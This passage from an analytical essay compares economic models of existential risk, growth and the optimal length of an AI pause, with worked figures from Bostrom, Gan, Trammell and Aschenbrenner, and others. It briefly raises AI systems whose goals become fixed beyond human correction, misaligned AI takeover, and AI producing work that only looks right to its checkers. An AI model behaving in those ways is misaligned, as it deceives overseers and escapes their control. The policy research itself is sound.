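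Faster growth lowers risk in two ways in this model. Society spends less time at each dangerous level, and because it expects a better future, it spends more on safety even before it becomes richer. The result holds at any positive discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations.

The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, 2 percent growth and a current hazard of 0.1 percent a year, taken from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. The simulated hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

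With these numbers, the paper's formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year while technology grows by 2 percent, because safety takes a growing share of what people could consume. Such a society would regulate dangerous technology very heavily. The paper says explicitly that it isn't an argument against such regulation, and that faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

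### Safety spending and convex transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let transition risk vary with speed raised to a power ζ. If safety policy never changes, going faster lowers cumulative risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1. If policy is optimal and society is already paying for safety, however, a brief acceleration lowers risk whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

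If β and γ are both 2, the limit is 3, so faster development would be safer even if the hazard rose with the square of speed.

This happens because the planner responds to the higher hazard by giving up more consumption, and the same sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Suppose that halving the risk of an experiment means halving consumption while it runs. Running two experiments at once then requires one period of reduced consumption instead of two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this fits some safety measures better than others. Monitoring sewage for new diseases covers any number of biology laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Much of AI testing is probably like the equipment, because each new system needs its own tests. I would therefore not rely on the higher limit for AI.

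Transition risk also makes a halt very different from a slowdown. A society that halts never runs the remaining experiments, while one that slows down still runs them all, only later. If transition risk were the only danger, halting would be the safest choice, even where slowing down would not reduce the risk.

### What changed after 2020

Leopold Aschenbrenner first presented the idea of a Kuznets curve for existential risk in a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which became a working paper in 2020. In his model, as summarised in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and annual risk rises with the size of the economy. Faster growth can still reduce total risk, because society becomes rich enough to shift its effort to safety sooner.

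The newer versions take the growth of technology as given and let society choose how much consumption to give up. They also add transition risk and show that faster development can lower state risk even without a policy response. The main claim is now more qualified. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called the trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory". According to the 2025 abstract, there is no trade-off below the safest growth rate, but there may be one above it.

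Thorstad objected that the 2020 model ties to consumption dangers that really come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism, but I think it does so only in part. Since consumption is C = A · s, we can rewrite their hazard as δ̄ · C^β · A^(α−β). In this formula, better technology always lowers the hazard if consumption is held fixed, because society can put the extra output into safety. The formula doesn't fit an AI system that would stay just as dangerous however much people spent on safety.

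Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that if society could never reduce the hazard through spending without cutting consumption towards zero, catastrophe would be unavoidable at any speed of development. That is true over an infinite future, but people would still have a good reason to delay the catastrophe.

### A very high peak of risk from AI

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, one reader objected that the argument may fail if the world is now at the foot of a very high peak of risk from AI. Staying at the foot might then be better than speeding over the top, which makes sense only when the peak is already near.

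Suppose that today's hazard of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, and that dangerous AI would raise it to 5 percent a year for ten years, after which the world would be safe. Those ten years would carry a cumulative hazard of 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving through the period twice as fast would shorten it to five years and lower the chance to 22 percent. A higher peak hazard therefore makes speed more valuable if society will go through the dangerous period anyway and the danger is state risk, which depends on how long the period lasts.

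For a long time, however, staying at the bottom is safer than either crossing. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take 250 years to accumulate as much risk as the fast crossing. A permanent halt eventually carries more total risk than crossing, but anyone who cares mainly about the next two centuries should prefer it on safety grounds. Someone who cares about the very long future should want to cross at some point, though not necessarily soon if delay could lower the peak.

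If the peak consists of transition risk instead, moving through it faster brings no benefit of this kind, and does harm if the risk is convex in speed. Much of the disagreement about AI therefore depends on whether the danger comes mostly from the existence of powerful systems or from building each new one.

### Policy that does not respond to danger

The Kuznets curve requires governments to spend more on safety as people become richer and the danger grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong if safety improves on a fixed timetable instead. Scaled so that the hazard starts at 1 percent a year, their formula is

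δ = 0.01 · A/(1 + t)²

where t is the number of years from now. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the total chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, it is about 2 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Here standing still is the safest choice, because safety arrives on the same dates whatever technology does.

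Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that slowing down lowers risk only if the failure of policy is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure doesn't seem very unlikely. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that current spending to reduce existential risk is far too low even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Growiec and Prettner add that the Kuznets curve may fail if countries do not coordinate, or if an AI system's goals become fixed before people recognise the danger. In the latter case, growing richer afterwards would not help, because nobody could use the money to correct the mistake.

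### Speeding up AI and nothing else

The state-risk result applies when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up. Speeding up vaccines alone would probably make the world safer, while speeding up the tools for designing viruses alone would probably make it more dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* notes this, but some readers have drawn conclusions about AI from the paper anyway. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, ends its discussion of the paper by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

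The best case for that conclusion is that AI could speed up research in almost every field, which would make faster AI similar to faster technology in general. But legislatures, courts and international negotiations, which also help keep people safe, would probably move at much the same pace as before. AI might also help people who design weapons sooner than it helps those who defend against them. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that standing still is risky, but it counts favouring safer technologies and shutting AI down among the strategies worth debating.

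### Whether safety work keeps pace

Even transition risk that is proportional to speed can be a reason to slow down if safety improves with time. Suppose a stretch of AI development carries a cumulative transition hazard of 0.5 with today's safety methods, and safety research halves the danger every five years. Covering the stretch in five years then carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, while covering it in twenty carries a 16 percent chance, because developers take more of the steps after safety methods have improved. If state risk is 0.1 percent a year, the extra fifteen years add less than 1.5 percentage points.

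However, if researchers can learn how to make stronger systems safe only by studying them, the danger halves with each given amount of progress rather than every five years, and the chance of catastrophe is the same at either speed. Both assumptions are probably partly true. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note in *Technology Speed Limits* that new laws, new institutions and safety research all take time. On the other side, Gan reports an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones.

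Society can also increase safety work without slowing AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger systems and making them safe. In the model, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving computing power from customers to safety lowers the chance to 51 percent without delaying any new system. The best rule Gan tested that also slows development lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

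That comparison allows customers to lose only 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during those months. If they are allowed to lose more, further cuts to their services become more harmful, and slowing development becomes a better way to free resources for safety. Slowing development is also more attractive if the company already uses most of its computing power to build stronger systems, because a given cut in that computing power then causes less delay.

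## Is there a best length for a pause?

If safety research takes time, people have a reason to delay launching a dangerous AI system. Let x now be the length of the delay. A longer delay makes the launch safer but postpones its benefits, and other dangers continue in the meantime. A pause has a best length if the first months add enough safety to justify the delay and later months don't.

### The best launch date for people now alive

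In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when society should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if all that matters is the life expectancy of people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where the patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon but could die of the illness first. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, while everyone alive today will die of something even if superintelligence is never launched.

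Bostrom assumes that before the launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years of life. The launch kills everyone with probability p. If it succeeds, new medicine cuts the death rate to m₁ = 1/1,400, about that of a healthy 20-year-old today, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years. If the choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life at any risk below 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

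Suppose instead that society can wait, and that safety research lowers the risk at a proportional rate r, so that p(x) = p₀e^(−rx). A person's expected remaining years are then

L(x) = (1 − e^(−m₀x))/m₀ + e^(−m₀x) · (1 − p(x))/m₁

The first term is the time the person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow.

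Waiting slightly longer gives the person that extra time, and it also lowers the launch risk at a rate of rp a year, with each unit of risk worth 1/m₁ years of life. But the person may die before the launch, at a rate of m₀, and so lose (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. Gains and losses balance when

1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above p* and harmful once the risk falls below it. Since the risk only falls, L has a single peak.

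If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and p* is 18.6 percent. A risk of 20 percent takes about eight months to fall to p*, and a risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years. Both results match Bostrom's table, and the same rule gives the other waits below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
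| None | 97.1% | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The table shows both kinds of corner optimum. Society should launch at once if the risk is already below p*, and never if the risk is above 97.1 percent and research cannot lower it. Between these extremes, the best wait is longest when research lowers the risk fairly slowly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but only 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent a year, because research then removes most of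 the risk quickly.

One entry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't fit the rule. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk. The rule gives about 31 years, so 14.3 is probably a copying error.

### What a successful launch is worth

These waits are short mainly because success brings 1,400 years of life. In the now-or-never version, Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 33 percent. He doesn't apply the timing model to that case, but the same rule works there. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, society should then wait until it reaches 6.4 percent, which takes almost 11 years from a starting risk of 20 percent.

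Discounting also lengthens the wait if lives after the launch are longer but no better, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries, most of which lie far in the future, while the danger of the launch is immediate. With a discount rate of ρ, the rule becomes p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). At a rate of 3 percent, someone facing a 50 percent risk that research cannot lower should never launch, whereas without discounting he should launch at once.

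If life after the launch is also better, people have more reason to hurry. The table shows how these assumptions change the answer when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumption | Launch once risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Only 20 extra years, no discounting | 6.4% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
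| The same, with life twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with life ten times as good | 32.4% | none | 4.1 years |

With 3 percent discounting, p* cannot rise above 34 percent in this example, however good life after the launch becomes. Once nearly all the value lies after the launch, people mainly want to survive to enjoy it, and a safer launch improves their chances enough to be worth some waiting.

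The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and there is no discounting, someone who can expect to live eight more years should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to people who are worse off, such as the old and the sick, would make the best launch date earlier.

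### Pausing once the system exists

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drops this assumption in its later models, because researchers may learn much faster once they can study the system they intend to launch. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is built, then at 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that.

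The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends when one of the phases ends. While research is fast, waiting another month is worthwhile, but when research slows, p* jumps and the risk may already be below it. The best length therefore depends heavily on when the easy safety work runs out, and Bostrom chose those dates for illustration.

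Bostrom also lets society speed up the period before the system exists. Suppose that period would last five years and lower the risk by only 5 percent a year. At a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the period entirely and still pause for 1.3 years at the end.

This plan assumes that the rapid progress at the end would be just as large if society reached that stage five years early. In the model, the fast phase begins as soon as the system exists, however little preparation came before. If researchers need those years to develop the methods they will use on the finished system, the loss from skipping them would be larger than in the model. Society would also have to be able to stop at the end, when the system is ready and its owners have the most to gain from using it.

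Safety tests can also change the best length. When Bostrom adds periodic tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if they go well and wait if they don't. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third phase, testing shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

If medicine that doesn't depend on superintelligence cut the death rate before launch to 1/1,400, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a lower discount rate as well, it would rise to about 15 years.

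### People not yet born

Bostrom leaves future generations out of all these calculations. He says the result is not his overall view of when to launch, and that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk for possible later work.

An earlier model, Damon Binder's "A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk" (2021), does include the survival of humanity. As Bostrom describes it, the model compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the background risk that builds up while society waits. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate.

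If m₁ is close to zero, Bostrom's condition has the same form:

rp/(1 − p) = m₀

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch rises, and the right side is the hazard of waiting. For a person, that hazard includes every cause of death and is 2.5 percent a year. For humanity, it includes only extinction or something equally permanent, because new people are born to replace those who die.

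Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, and the future is long enough that a few decades without superintelligence hardly matter. If safety research lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year, society should wait until that risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months if future people don't count. Whether they count therefore affects the best length of a pause far more than discounting or the quality of life does.

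A compromise still gives a long wait. If humanity's survival is worth as much in total as the 1,400 years that everyone now alive would gain, the best wait with a starting risk of 20 percent is about six and a half years.

Several readers of an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it leaves out future people. One argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. The now-or-never version does imply this. A 4 percent chance of 1,400 years of life has an expected value of 56 years, so by this reasoning a generation with 40 years left should accept a 96 percent chance of human extinction.

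Another reader objected that life-years don't measure everything people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that his analysis could be one part of a more complex moral view. He wrote that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, but that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. He also agreed that people might well quote the paper as a general argument for speed.

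A third reader defended the approach by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. That is a good reason to give people now alive a lot of weight, but not to ignore everyone else. Even moderate concern for later generations is enough to lengthen the best pause from months to years.

### Why the risk of catastrophe alone gives no best length

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks how a pause changes the probability of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Developers stop building stronger systems for x months but keep running existing ones. They then resume the same development path with whatever safety knowledge they have gained.

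Let w be the monthly hazard from the existing system when the pause begins, and let Λ be the cumulative hazard of everything that lies ahead. Safety research lowers all of these hazards at a proportional rate m. The total is

H(x) = w(1 − e^(−mx))/m + Λe^(−mx)

where the first term is the danger during the pause and the second is what remains afterwards. Its slope is

H′(x) = e^(−mx)(w − mΛ)

The factor e^(−mx) is always positive, and w − mΛ doesn't depend on x, so every later month of the pause changes the total hazard in the same direction as the first, by a smaller amount each time. The best pause is therefore the longest one allowed if the first month lowers the hazard, and none if the first month raises it.

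If safety knowledge reduces the danger of waiting and the danger ahead in the same proportion, the comparison between them never changes, so a pause that is worthwhile at first stays worthwhile. In Bostrom's model, safety research lowers the risk of the launch but does nothing for people dying of cancer or old age. The harm from waiting stays high while further research reduces the launch risk by less and less, and at some point waiting stops being worthwhile.

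Gan applies his formula to the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months at full speed with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Λ is therefore ln 4, or 1.386. The scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At the start, w is 0.00235 a month and m is 0.0861, so the first month of a pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about mΛ − w = 0.117.

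A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 to the total hazard while it lasts, but it multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, lowering it from 1.386 to 0.493. The new total is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. An endless pause would leave only the hazard from the existing system, which totals w/m = 0.027, or about a 2.7 percent chance of catastrophe.

The 40 and 75 percent figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group gave the 40 percent figure for a regulatory system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect, and he chose m to reproduce it. The calculation therefore shows what the judgments imply about the productivity of safety research, but it is not evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk that much. Other forecasters start from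 lower figures. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

### Pausing early or late

The pause in Gan's scenario works well because it comes early, when the existing system is fairly safe and most of the danger still lies ahead. But after about 16 of the 18 months, w exceeds mΛ, and a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the total risk.

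Bostrom's advice to pause late could still be right if stronger systems make safety research more productive. Gan tested this with a 12-month pause in which the computing power freed from development goes to safety research. If research stays equally productive and old results keep their value, it is best to start immediately, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period.

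The best starting time becomes clearly later only if half of what researchers learn at the beginning also becomes useless by the end. The best pause then starts a little after month nine and cuts the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. So in this scenario the case for a late pause depends on two favourable assumptions, and the advantage is small even with both.

A pause can lower the chance of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. The existing system keeps running and adding danger during the pause, but computing power also keeps growing. If developers use it when they resume, they pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points for this reason alone. He assumes that the transition risk of each advance doesn't depend on speed.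 If it rises steeply with speed, the rush after the pause could make matters worse.

### Giving delay its own cost

The all-or-nothing result disappears once each month of delay costs something that safety research doesn't reduce. Suppose that every month of waiting lowers the value of a safe outcome by a fraction c. Society should then minimise H(x) + cx, and the best length satisfies

e^(−mx) = c/(mΛ − w)

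or x = ln((mΛ − w)/c)/m. The safety gained from each further month shrinks while the cost stays the same, so there is an interior optimum, provided that the first month is worth its cost.

In Gan's scenario, if c is 1/480, the monthly death rate before launch in Bostrom's model, the best pause is about 47 months. If c is 1 percent a month, perhaps because a rival may take the lead, the best pause is 29 months. At 5 percent it is 10 months, and above 11.7 percent society shouldn't pause at all. These lengths depend on the same uncertain inputs as before. But two people can agree completely about the danger of AI and still want pauses of very different lengths, because they disagree about how much society loses with each month of delay.

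Gan also finds that an intermediate length is best when he counts what customers lose. He considers plans that keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling, in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its systems at the original pace. If safety research is as productive as in his main scenario, customers lose the least when the first stage lasts 7.5 months. They lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services, compared with 5 percent when it lasts a full year. A shorter first stage means less time without any service, but the company has to put more computing power into safety later.

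### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a certain level and that a pause will not last too long. Gan shows that it may be impossible to keep both promises. He allows every stage of development to arrive at most 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up. He caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

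Without any safety research, the final system in the scenario would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, safety research has to halve that hazard almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take about three months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay.

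Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so that may be less comfortable than it seems. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short even if all computing power goes to safety, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

He also finds a plan that does keep them if productivity is at least 0.69 times his assumed value. The company does only safety research for the first year, then repeats its original path of development a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it, and safety research gets the rest. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers receive no service for 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

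The plan relies on early research continuing to protect later systems. If half of that knowledge is lost as systems grow stronger, the plan needs 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.2 times. A government that promised both a ceiling and a deadline today would therefore be relying on a number nobody has measured, and would have to break one of the promises if research proved too slow.

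A monthly ceiling also protects less than it may seem to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plan's total risk is much lower because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Does each further month help less or more?

Both models assume that research lowers risk by a constant proportion, so the first month of a pause removes the most risk and each later month removes less. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, discussed this assumption online. MacAskill suggested that they might disagree because Dai thought short pauses or slowdowns would do very little. Dai replied that his main argument didn't depend on this, but gave three reasons why longer pauses could bring increasing returns.

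The first is that a good outcome may require people to solve several problems, all of them correctly. Dai illustrates this with the function

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

We can read f as the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years, although Dai doesn't specify the unit. f starts at one half, and the chance of failure halves every ten years, so f is concave. For four such problems with independent outcomes, the chance of solving them all is f⁴.

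| Length of pause (years) | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |
| 40 | 97% | 88% |

With four problems, the first five years add 11 percentage points and the next five add 14. If q is the chance of failing at one problem and f = 1 − q, the second derivative of f⁴ has the same sign as 4q − 1. The curve is therefore convex until x = 10, when q falls to one quarter, and concave after that. With two problems it would be concave from the start, and with eight it would be convex for the first 20 years.

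MacAskill and Dai spoke of the curve of risk against time, which can be confusing because Dai's function measures the chance of success. Where that chance is convex, the remaining risk is concave, and either way each further year helps more than the one before.

A short pause can be worthwhile even when returns are increasing. With four problems, the first year raises the chance of success from 6.3 to 8.1 percent, an increase of almost a third. If each year of delay makes a successful outcome 2.5 percent less valuable, the first year is easily worth it. The logarithm of welfare is then 4 ln f − 0.025x, which is concave even where f⁴ is convex, so there is still a single best length, about 26 years with four problems and 9 years with one.

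The shape matters more if delay has a cost whether or not people succeed, such as the expense of enforcing the pause. Suppose each year of delay is as bad as losing 2.5 percentage points of the chance of success. With four problems, any pause shorter than about nine years is worse than none, but an 18-year pause is slightly better than none. Someone who judged the 18-year pause by its first year would wrongly reject it, like the regulator in the brewery example.

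Dai's second reason is that a long pause would give people time to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation of more capable researchers could speed up the work. His third is that humanity may need to reach a certain level of understanding before it can make good decisions about AI. If so, the time just before that point would be worth the most. Both are possible, but much more speculative than the first. The third is also hard to act on, since people who lacked that understanding would have trouble telling how far away it was.

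AI systems might do some of this work, which would make a short pause more useful. Dai warned that relying on them could backfire, because people can check progress on such problems only with their own judgment, and it may be easier for AI systems to produce work that looks right than to make real progress.

The right shape probably depends on what the pause is for. If developers mainly need to test a finished system and repair known faults, the first months are likely to help most. Dai had a more demanding aim, a future close to the best possible. Achieving it could require answering many separate questions, and a pause of a few months might settle only a few.

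## What if nobody knows how dangerous the activity is?

The islanders on the volcano knew how much hazard each well added. With a new technology, people may have only a range of guesses about the hazard, and they learn more as they go.

Suppose a new kind of AI system is either perfectly safe or carries a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, and the two are equally likely. At first the effective rate is the average, 1 percent. Now imagine a thousand societies in this position, 500 of them with the safe kind. After 50 years, all 500 are still there, along with about 184 of the others. A society that has survived so far therefore has only a 27 percent chance of having the dangerous kind, and its effective hazard rate is down to 0.54 percent. The chance of surviving T years is

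½ + ½e^(−0.02T)

and the cumulative hazard H, which is minus the logarithm of this, rises more and more slowly and never exceeds 0.69.

H is concave here, although the true hazard rate is constant in either case. The single-peak theorem doesn't apply because it requires a convex H. Suppose everything a society has is worth 120 without the AI, and each year of use adds 1. Expected welfare is 120 if the society never uses the AI, falls to 116 at 37 years of use, returns to 120 at about 80 years and reaches 125 at 100 years. A society that could use the system for at most 60 years should never start, but one that could use it for 100 years should use it the whole time. Most of the danger comes early, and a society that survives it probably has a safe system.

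### An unknown threshold

The danger may instead depend on how far people go. Suppose catastrophe follows at once if capability, x, passes a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and M. The chance of reaching x safely is 1 − x/M, and the hazard of the next small step, per unit of x, is 1/(M − x). If M is 10, the hazard is 0.1 at the start and 0.2 at level 5. It rises because each safe step rules out the levels below it, leaving a smaller range in which the threshold can lie.

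This makes H convex, so there is a single peak. If the value of survival is V₀ + x, then

W(x) = (1 − x/10)(V₀ + x)

and the best stopping point is (10 − V₀)/2, or zero if that is negative. A society with a V₀ of 6 should stop at level 2, and one with a V₀ of 10 should not start.

Levels that people have already passed are known to be safe. If the society with a V₀ of 6 has reached level 5, it should go no further, because the next step would raise its value by about 9 percent per unit but carry a hazard of 20 percent. But returning to level 2 would not make it any safer. Tsur and Zemel (1996) found the same pattern in a model of greenhouse gases with an unknown tipping point. In their model, the best policy is to stay put at any pollution level within a range, rather than to move to a single best level.

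The hazard rises because people believe the threshold must lie below M. Suppose instead that they have no upper limit in mind, and put the chance of reaching x safely at 10/(10 + x). The first step is as dangerous as before, but the hazard then falls, to 0.067 at level 5. A society with a V₀ of 6 should never stop in this case, because each step adds proportionally more value than hazard. So two people who agree about the danger of the next step can still disagree completely about how far to go.

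The right level of activity also depends on the kind of damage it might cause. *Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) studies how to manage a resource such as a fish stock. If heavy fishing makes it more likely that the stock will start to regrow more slowly, the manager should fish less. If it makes a total collapse more likely, the answer is ambiguous, because fishing less lowers the chance of collapse, but any fish left in the water may be lost, which is a reason to catch them now. That reason applies to AI only to the extent that people could enjoy its benefits before a catastrophe.

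### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The activity level is the share of sectors that have switched. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster arrives at a random date, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none is coming, as in the example of the 0 or 2 percent hazard.

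Write O and N for what a sector produces with the old and the new technology, and d for the damage the new one does after a disaster, as a multiple of N. If the technologies start out equally good, the rule is to switch when

N − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The term in brackets is the lasting loss for a sector that is stuck, where ρ is the discount rate and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

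In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will occur, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Their rule also gives the earlier dates in the table.

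| Share of sectors using the new technology | Year, at 2.6% growth | Year, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| The first sector | 18 | 9 |
| A quarter | 29 | 37 |
| Half | 35 | 48 |
| Three quarters | 40 | 54 |
| All | 43 | 59 |

Adoption speeds up because the same drop in the believed probability of disaster cuts expected damage by a larger proportion when that probability is already low. A drop from 20 to 18 percent reduces expected damage by only a tenth, but a drop from 4 to 2 percent halves it, which makes adoption worthwhile for sectors with much more to lose.

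The faster-growing technology should start earlier, because it soon produces more than the old one. But it should take longer to spread, because its damage grows as fast as its output. Permanent damage that starts at $1 a year, discounted at 4 percent, adds up to about $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The benefits also extend so far into the future that a few years' delay loses comparatively little.

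Part of this result comes from holding the discount rate at 4 percent however fast the economy grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to rich people as to poor ones, which they acknowledge is a limitation. With CRRA utility, distant damage would count for less as people grew richer, and the total would rise less steeply. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, so adoption there should be faster when growth is faster.

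A firm that bears only part of the damage will switch to the technology too early. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector separately or, where that isn't feasible, barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a disaster has become unlikely.

Waiting is valuable in this model because, if a disaster happened, the sectors that had not yet switched would be unharmed and could learn from it. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. The case for gradual adoption therefore applies to existential risks only if warning signs would appear first, or if people could discover the danger without causing the catastrophe.

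### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. His model has two periods, and in each one society chooses a level of adoption x between zero and one. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's x, so society learns nothing unless it uses the AI.

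Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society learns after the first period whether the AI is harmful and can then withdraw it, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40 percent chance of harm. At 30 percent, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. In the second, it has a 70 percent chance of gaining 1, and otherwise it stops. The expected gain of 0.7 in the second period outweighs the expected loss in the first, so full adoption is still worthwhile.

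If society can't reverse adoption, the best level can be in between. At a 20 percent chance of harm, it is two thirds in the first period, where someone who expected to learn nothing would choose full adoption. At 28 percent, it is about 43 percent, where someone who expected to learn nothing would choose zero. Above about 29 percent, society should stay out altogether. (These figures follow from Gans's assumptions. The formulas printed in the 2024 version give different ones because of slips in the algebra.)

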